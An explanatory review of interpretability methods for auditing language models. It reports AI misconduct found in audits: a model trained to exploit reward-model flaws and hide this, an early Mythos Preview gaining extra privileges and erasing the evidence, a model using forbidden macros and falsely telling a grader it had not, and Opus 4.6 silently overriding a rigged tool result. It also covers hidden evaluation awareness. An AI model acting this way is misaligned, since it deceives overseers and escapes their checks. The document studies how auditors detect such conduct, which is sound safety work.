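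Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs on three open models with the standard method. As explained variance rose, so did the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects. An index averaging the two correlated with explained variance at 0.78 to 0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence of a link between reconstruction and confabulation than they appear, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, and half the index measures bad writing. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction necessarily increases confabulation. Their result differs from the flat confabulation rate for Claude, perhaps because the models and judges differ, but neither team saw confabulation decline.

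The warm start also affects the explanations. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment in which NLAs with different starting descriptions reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but some gave much less plausible explanations than others. The reconstructor can apparently produce nearly the same vector from many different texts.

### What the score cannot reward

Lek and colleagues use a small example to show that true information may not improve the standard score. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four vectors of length 1: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). Without a description, the reconstructor can do no better than guess one of them, say right. The squared error is 0 if the activation points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, so the average is 2.

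Now suppose the description says "horizontal". This is true, and it halves the possibilities. But a guess of right still has an error of 0 or 4, so the average is still 2 and the verbalizer earns nothing for the information. In general the best possible average error is

2 − 2 × (length of the average of the remaining vectors),

and left and right average to zero. A description that says "right or up" also leaves two possibilities, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a length of 0.71, so the best error falls to 0.59. The score rewards one description and ignores the other, although both rule out half the candidates.

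Their remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the true vector points right and the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6), which is equally close to right and up. Without a description, the best estimate lies between the two. The description "horizontal" rules out up, and left is far away, so the estimate moves close to the truth. The reward adds up the description's benefit over many noise levels, because an almost clean copy already reveals the vector and an almost pure noise copy is no help. In the example, the reward for "horizontal" is about 0.69 nats (one bit) higher than for an uninformative description, which is the information gained by halving the possibilities.

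The table compares the methods. The accuracy column shows how often questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, were answered correctly from the description alone.

| Target model | NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Accuracy | Writing defects per description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Anthropic's release | 92.6% | 79.4% | 2.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | standard, retrained | 83.7% | 79.7% | 1.63 |
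| Qwen 2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Anthropic's release | 83.1% | 84.7% | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | standard, retrained | 77.8% | 84.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | standard, retrained | 81.3% | 77.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduces confabulation with little loss of accuracy, but most claims still lack support. The four-direction example doesn't fully explain the improvement, because it shows that the standard score can fail to reward a true statement but doesn't show that it rewards false ones. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their own reward may still favour unsupported wording. They also caution that their runs differed in ways other than the reward, and that language models did all the judging.

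### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Even a description with no false statements about the text could be wrong about what the activation does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) distinguish identifying an activation from characterising it, which means saying what it is for. For example, a description might say that an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it reflects the model's choice to break bad news gently. The mention of the words identifies the activation, and the claim about the model's choice characterises it.

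The reconstructor may use only the part of the explanation about the words. If so, deleting the part about bad news leaves the score unchanged. Replacing that part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the rebuilt vector. The score doesn't measure whether either account is correct. Editing the model could test this, because the two accounts predict different changes in its output.

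Šekrst and Geld contrast reconstruction scores with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model first represents Texas and then answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A different answer could have refuted the explanation, whereas a wrong explanation can still get a good reconstruction score.

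Šekrst and Geld argue that the "mouse" and "penalty" edits don't answer this objection. Changing a word in the description changed what the model did, but they say this shows only that the word leads the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. The evidence about the activation's role came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. They also doubt that the second experiment reveals a belief about rewards, because the vector carries the content of the edit and the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers earn a penalty.

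Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the training objective doesn't require faithful explanations, that the verbalizer might infer more than the activation contains, and that users should treat its output as hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld credit them with supporting every case study by some independent method. The remaining disagreement is about cases with no good independent check, such as a production model's hidden goals, where auditors most want help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer has less opportunity to add inferences than a model asked about a whole transcript, since it receives only one activation.

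Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using the descriptions as evidence. First, researchers should test a sample of the claims about an activation's role by intervening on the model. Second, they should report those claims separately from the ones that merely identify the activation. Third, they should publish the error rate for checkable claims, treat it as a minimum for the uncheckable ones, and demand stronger evidence where a mistake would have serious consequences. For the first condition, they suggest editing a claim, rebuilding the activation and steering with the difference, as in the rhyme experiment. This test would be easy to run, but it has the same weakness they found in the "penalty" result, because the model might be responding to the content of the edit.

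### Training the model instead of the reader

The argument about identification is partly one of principle, but one can also measure how much individual claims contribute to the score. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in descriptions by the released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B with a false one. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only about 2% of cases. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved the score, while masking their content words ruined it, which suggests that the score depends on the general subject and hardly at all on particular facts.

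The 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. When Dingeto tried a similar test on topics known to be present in the activation, it detected only 28% of them. But even if the true figure were several times higher than 2%, most specific claims would still have little effect on the score.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where a program has a record of every fact. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code made of false statements. For example, a verbalizer might write "lamp" whenever a story contains a key, and the reconstructor would learn that "lamp" means a key. A separately trained reconstructor could not use these codes. When it replaced the original, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect.

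Anthropic's rewriting tests might miss such a code, because a paraphrase or French translation would still mention a lamp. Nobody has shown that the Claude NLAs contain such codes, and Dingeto's models were tiny. Swapping in an independent reconstructor would be a natural way to test for these codes.

Rewarding the verbalizer directly for claims that affect the reconstruction did not help, since it learned to restructure its sentences instead. Dingeto therefore changes the target model. The method, RECAP, adds simple linear classifiers that read the model's activations during training and predict chosen facts. The model minimises

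(language-modelling loss) + *w* × (classifiers' loss),

so it learns to keep those facts in a form that a linear probe can read. The weight *w* sets how much this matters relative to predicting text.

In the artificial setting, new NLAs trained on such a model stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. Dingeto then trained Pythia-160M further, with 64 content words as the chosen facts. A new probe detected whether a word had occurred recently with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a control model, and the model's predictions were hardly any worse. A new verbalizer improved less. Only 44% of the words it stated were correct, compared with 6% for the control.

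Dingeto concludes that a probe should be used to check the written explanations. On the modified model, the probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96. The AUC was still 0.95 when an adversary chose the false claims that lowered the reconstruction score least, while the control's probe fell to chance.

RECAP works only for facts that someone chose in advance, and only for a model whose training they control. The readable form also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. In the Pythia experiment, the chosen facts were words in the recent text, which an auditor could check by reading the text. Extending the method to goals or beliefs would require correct labels for them during training, which researchers lack. Editing the relevant activations also hardly changed the model's behaviour, so a fact can be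 readable without the model using it.

### Putting questions to an activation

An NLA describes whatever helps reconstruction, which may not be what the researcher wants to know. Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Its training data comes from conversations where the answer is known. For instance, if the target model is instructed in its system prompt to talk like a pirate, the model being trained receives the target's activations and learns to answer that the assistant will talk like a pirate.

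Activation oracles, from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, extend this approach with more varied training. Besides answering questions about system prompts, the oracles are trained to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is positive, and to predict the words before or after the activation's position. An oracle receives activations through placeholder tokens in its prompt. The method doesn't test the oracle's answers by reconstructing the activations from them.

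The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, other researchers had trained a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle could identify the word from activations at the token that opens the assistant's turn, even though the oracle had trained only on the model as it was before it learned the word.

Anthropic's researchers worry that an oracle may report its own inferences as the model's. For example, a model's activations might encode several details about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, which the oracle could then infer from those details. Li and colleagues tested for this problem in two older methods: a LatentQA-trained verbalizer and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model without extra training.

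They first checked whether the usual test questions require activations. Given only the input text, an ordinary Llama model averaged 64% on six kinds of factual question. The LatentQA verbalizer also averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral, a model from Mistral, using the text alone worked better than either method. In a separate experiment, text recovered from activations was often enough to answer the questions. Together, these results mean that a high score on such questions is weak evidence of what the target model knows.

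Li and colleagues then wrote biographies of invented people and trained a target model on the biographies. The verbalizer did not see them, so it could answer correctly only by reading the target's knowledge or by guessing from the names.

| Invented people | Correct country, LatentQA verbalizer |
| --- | --- |
| Attributes that fit the name | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled between people | 3% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% |

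The verbalizer had mostly inferred its answers from the names. When it was given activations from the target trained on shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned. When only the verbalizer had been trained on the invented people, it still gave their attributes.

This is good evidence that a verbalizer can present its own knowledge as the target's, but weaker evidence that verbalizers can't read what a target knows. In a related test, a linear probe recovered only 18% to 38% of the attributes, so the activations may not have held much of this information in an accessible form. The secret-word result suggests that verbalizers can read what a target knows, since neither the prompt nor the oracle's training supplied the secret. Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but an NLA's verbalizer usually starts as a copy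 of the target, so the two share most of their knowledge. Li and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it then is to tell which model's knowledge appears in the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also fine-tuned NLA verbalizers into oracles. The NLA training helped, but training a model to reproduce the preceding words often worked about as well and took less compute. Rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by as much as 10%. The researchers found the oracles' false answers harder to recognise than an NLA's, because the question suggests something to make up.

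### What a model can put into words

All these methods assume that words can capture what matters in an activation. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* approached this from the model's side, by looking for the directions in an activation that make the model more likely to say particular words, now or later. The method doesn't train a verbalizer. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation affects the model's final vectors at the same and later positions, and average the result over a thousand texts. This gives a matrix *J*, and the score of each word for an activation *h* comes from

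softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)),

where *W* is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into word scores, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to say "spider" from whatever makes the word likely in one sentence. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix of slopes, and call the activations one can build from a few of these word directions the J-space.

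Swapping directions in this space changes what the model reports and how it reasons. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6, although the prompt named neither animal. A single swap from "France" to "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.

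Other abilities don't depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French and offered Victor Hugo as a French-language author. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents throughout, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

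The lens is itself an approximation. Apart from some extensions, it covers only single-token concepts, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. It also shows what a model is ready to output, which may not be true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model may hold information it can't express, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor, and that an NLA would miss it. The Spanish passage makes this concern more concrete. An NLA is not strictly limited to the J-space, because its verbalizer is specially trained to read activations. Its score must come largely from outside the J-space, since Anthropic estimates that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, while NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance. If the two measures are roughly comparable, a description could omit everything the model was silently reasoning about and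 lose only a small part of its reconstruction score.

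## What features can tell us about a model's behaviour

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone find what caused the behaviour or predict what the model will do if the situation changes. Reconstruction scores don't measure either of these. Researchers have tested SAEs and NLAs on both tasks, and the results are better for flaws planted in a model than for ordinary behaviour.

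### An audit with a known answer

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a secret and then test whether an investigator can uncover it. Marks and colleagues designed one in which the model exploits flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, and some are dangerous, such as marking down advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

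The investigator is an AI agent. It wins only if it discovers that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models, so noticing the chocolate is not enough.

In an earlier study, also led by Bricken, agents could win with the help of an SAE, but only if the SAE's training text included the invented documents. Without them, the SAE did not learn clear latents for flaws in reward models, and in a real audit nobody knows in advance which documents to include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raised two concerns about this result. First, the successful SAE may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for the incriminating documents, which would fit Marks's remark that ordinary semantic search competed well with SAEs in an auditing exercise. Second, SAEs may miss ideas that are rarely stated outright in their training text, or that a model pieces together from many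 documents.

For the 2026 game, the team therefore trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it did not know about the original study. The agent could always question the model, and in some runs it could also use the SAE, the NLA or a search of the training data. Anthropic reports that agents with the NLA but no access to the training data found the cause in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without the NLA found it in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

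In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the NLA's descriptions of activations throughout the reply. In some of these, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, the agent found the habit described as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. The NLA's advantage was limited to revealing that connection, since it did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

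The NLA could name something absent from its own training text because it started as a copy of the audited model, which had read the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training brought out this knowledge. But as with Li and colleagues' verbalizer, the description may come more from the NLA's own weights than from the activation. An auditor could still win the game with such a description, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model was representing when it added the chocolate.

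A success rate of 13% is still useful if an auditor can do many runs. Twenty independent runs would have a 94% chance of at least one success, compared with at most 46% at a rate of 3%. However, the auditor would have to recognise the right report among about seventeen wrong ones and choose a suitable layer. The output of an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never reward models, while the successful NLA used a layer just before the middle.

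Access to training data could make the NLA unnecessary. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with all the training data did worse because they expected the cause to be in the later stages of training and mostly searched there. The NLA helped these agents, but not those limited to the pretraining text.

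### Two puzzles from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated problems that nobody had planted in the model. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

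They then counted references to languages in the NLA's descriptions of five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language of the eventual reply appeared long before the switch, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. The model seemed to fixate on small hints that the user was not a native English speaker.

This suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess the user's "real" language from an English prompt. The researchers searched for such examples and found them, which makes the explanation much more credible, though retraining the model without them would be a more direct test.

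In the second case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report tool results accurately.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to mislead the user.

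An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, and a latent for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both, but more strongly to its own earlier calculation. The graph provides much less evidence about whether the model meant to deceive anyone. The conclusion that it did not depends on the lack of deception-related descriptions at earlier tokens, which is weaker evidence.

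Two older Claude models could often guess these explanations without an NLA. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described four of the NLA paper's case studies to them without revealing the causes, and asked for five guesses. The two cases not discussed above were the planned rhyme and a problem that the model kept answering wrongly, apparently because it had memorised a wrong answer, even though its own working gave the right one. In every case, each older model had the published explanation among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. For the ignored tool result, it was the first guess every time.

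The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, so they may have included the most telling details. Even so, the result weakens the case for NLAs as a source of ideas about a particular odd behaviour. However, Opus 4.5 ranked the faulty translations first in only three of ten attempts, and an auditor still has to find out which guess is right. Karvonen and colleagues argue that interpretability tools should improve at this.

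### Measuring unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and can easily detect it when the model mentions it. In one run of a blackmail test like the one Haiku 4.5 faced, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and did not say it suspected a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

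Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such descriptions to measure evaluation awareness. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had a language model check the NLA's description of each token for signs of evaluation awareness. They flagged the transcript if it found signs in even one description. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and its grades matched theirs 97% of the time.

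Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed the situation in three ways that should raise or lower such a belief and checked whether the measurement moved in the same direction.

They first compared tests with real use. The measured rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems. It was below 1% on ordinary conversations from Claude.ai. Among 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, the measurement flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

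Next they steered the model along the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. On all six sets of tests they tried, steering towards awareness raised the measured rate and steering away lowered it. This shows that the NLA picks up content about testing when someone adds it to the activations, but it is weaker support for the claim that the content amounts to a belief. Šekrst and Geld's objection to the edited "penalty" description applies here too.

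For the last manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts in eleven sets of tests to look more realistic. One chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven sets, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

All three results support using the measurement to compare one set of tests with another. They do not calibrate it, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The choice of 50 tokens has a large effect by itself. Suppose each description has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, independently of the others. The chance of flagging a transcript by mistake is then

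1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

At 1% per description it would be about 39%, and with more tokens either figure would rise.

The measurement can also be too low. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. The replies were thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens usually missed the short passage where the model stated them. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to that passage did not refer to these suspicions.

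A third difficulty is deciding what counts as awareness. One of the positive examples for SWE-bench describes text "consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise the format without treating the situation as a test in a way that affects its choices, so the 26% may partly measure how well known the benchmark is.

A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the question could prompt the model to notice clues it had overlooked, and because a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledge that linear probes might work as well.

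### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, a broader test based on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI investigator looks through a model's answers to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, for anything unexpected. It then edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function with two parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". When "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The parameter names caused this kind of mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 answers with the original names but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters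 "a" and "b".

For each experiment, a second AI agent, the predictor, reads the transcript and gives the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted the correct answer as yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. In some runs the predictor can also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times, with up to 32 tokens per request for the NLA and SAE. The table shows the predictor's AUC on 1,294 questions about Gemma.

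| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. Changing the number of requests or tokens made no difference for Opus. The tools did not help on Qwen3-8B either.

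The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the questions where the edit mattered and 10% of those where it did not, usually to "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the first group and rose from 74% to 81% on the second, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Vaguer clues were more common, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could already work out from the transcript. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc", although the user had not named a channel. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, of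 whom xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a well-known example.

This looks very different from the auditing games, where similar tools clearly helped. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is easier to find because it brings in something foreign. If a model trained to hide the word "moon" has activations about the moon during a conversation on cooking, an auditor only needs to notice that they don't belong. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually already in the prompt, alongside many things that have no effect. The auditor has to work out which part of the prompt matters, and can't do that from a list of what the model represents.

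CHIVE covers only behaviour that someone can explain by editing the prompt. For such behaviour, running the experiment is the better method, and a full investigation costs about $1 to $2. The predictors had to work without steering or ablation, since intervening on the model would have come close to running the experiment. The result is therefore a bad sign for passive readings of activations, particularly when no experiment can check them, but it doesn't count against using SAE latents for causal tests.

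Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments to train two Qwen models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Both improved a great deal and roughly matched Opus 4.8, which had only the transcripts. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's results, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama predicted its own, and vice versa. The models had apparently learned from the examples how a particular model tends to behave, and there was no sign that they had drawn on their own internal states.

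### Latent knowledge, hints and longer training

NLAs are better suited to other questions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could bring out latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has but fails to report when asked. They used Qwen3-8B and three properties of a text's author: a blogger's age group, the period when a book's author wrote, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. These properties help predict the next word, but chat training does little to encourage a model to talk about them.

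They asked Qwen to name each property, using 32 wordings of the question, from either the text or the NLA's descriptions of a few activations. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. This is one of the few results in which an NLA beats reading the text. But the advantage depends on the reader. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was, so an auditor with a stronger model would have less use for the NLA. An auditor of the most capable model available would have no stronger model to use.

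Hints were a harder case. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a square next to the correct answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. If Qwen chose a wrong answer, they removed the last square and asked again to see whether the square had misled it or it would have been wrong anyway. They then tested whether a judge could use the NLA's description of the activation at the square to tell the two cases apart.

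They also improved the NLA. The new version reads activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens, and near the end of training a judge rewards it for accurate claims about the text. It did better on most tests, including those for the historical period and the writer's native language, but not on those for the blogger's age or the hint. Bazzani and Mossing suspect, in light of CHIVE, that activations contain little information about whether a hint changed the answer, because that depends on what the model would have done without the hint.

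All the tests improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400 steps, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for the historical period and for naming a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem. An auditor who chose the NLA with the highest explained variance could therefore end up with a less useful one. Rewarding accurate claims throughout training did not solve this, because the descriptions became vague.

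Which activations to examine also depends on what one is looking for. In another test, a broken tool made Qwen's task impossible, and Qwen invented a record without admitting it. The NLA's descriptions of the invented passage sometimes contained phrases like "mock license records", and did so more often when the NLA received the passage's average activation instead of a single one. For a model trained to hide a secret word, averaging made detection worse, because the word was mostly detectable at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

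### What system cards use the tools for

A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE latents to investigate the model's behaviour.

Their role grew in the following cards. *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts during training and monitored latents for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, Anthropic also examined latents for "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Unlike SAEs, NLAs take too much compute for this kind of monitoring, so Anthropic's researchers used them on individual incidents.

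In one of those, an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing report that the NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. In another, the instructions forbade macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code). The model used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader that this line might mislead. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to look for more cases of unspoken reasoning about a grader.

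Such uses are hard to check. Karvonen and colleagues note that in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic applies interpretability tools to questions without a known answer, such as whether a model had negative emotions it did not express, and hedges most of the findings.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, rates how a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with the earlier 16% and 26%, for which a sign of awareness was enough.

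In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems right to me, and CHIVE strengthens it. If the cause of a behaviour is almost never stated in readings of activations, a judge who connects awareness to a choice is probably inferring the connection. A better test would be to steer the model away from awareness and measure whether it behaves worse. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 included steering of this kind.

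### What a missing latent can rule out

An auditor will often search the active latents for deception and find none. If a latent is inactive on every token, setting it to zero changes nothing, so the model's reply did not depend on it. This rules out very little, because the dictionary may have no latent for the kind of deception involved, as the SAE in the auditing game had none for reward-model bias. The information may also be at another layer or token, in the reconstruction error, or spread over latents with other labels.

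Two of CHIVE's examples show that such an absence can be unreliable evidence. When a user asked for a small model to run a chatbot, Gemma recommended one that cannot generate text. The NLA's descriptions did not mention the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't. The predictor correctly predicted that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not help. In the other example, Gemma had to write an introduction for a tabloid story about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected", and it made up a story about secret charity. The NLA's description of "crew" did not mention charity, so the predictor treated the word as unimportant. But when "crew" was replaced with "fans", Gemma no longer wrote about charity.

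How much an absence counts depends on how often the tool detects the thing when it is there. Suppose 10% of transcripts involve deception, and a latent is active on 90% of those and 1% of the rest. If it is inactive, the chance of deception falls from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 1.1%.

If the latent is active on only 20% of deceptive transcripts, the chance falls only to 8.2%, and the auditor has learned almost nothing.

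Auditors rarely know which of these cases they are in, because they have few confirmed examples of a model deceiving someone without being trained or instructed to. They can estimate the detection rate on models trained to deceive. But planted behaviour seems unusually easy to detect, so the estimate would probably be too high for the deception they worry about most.
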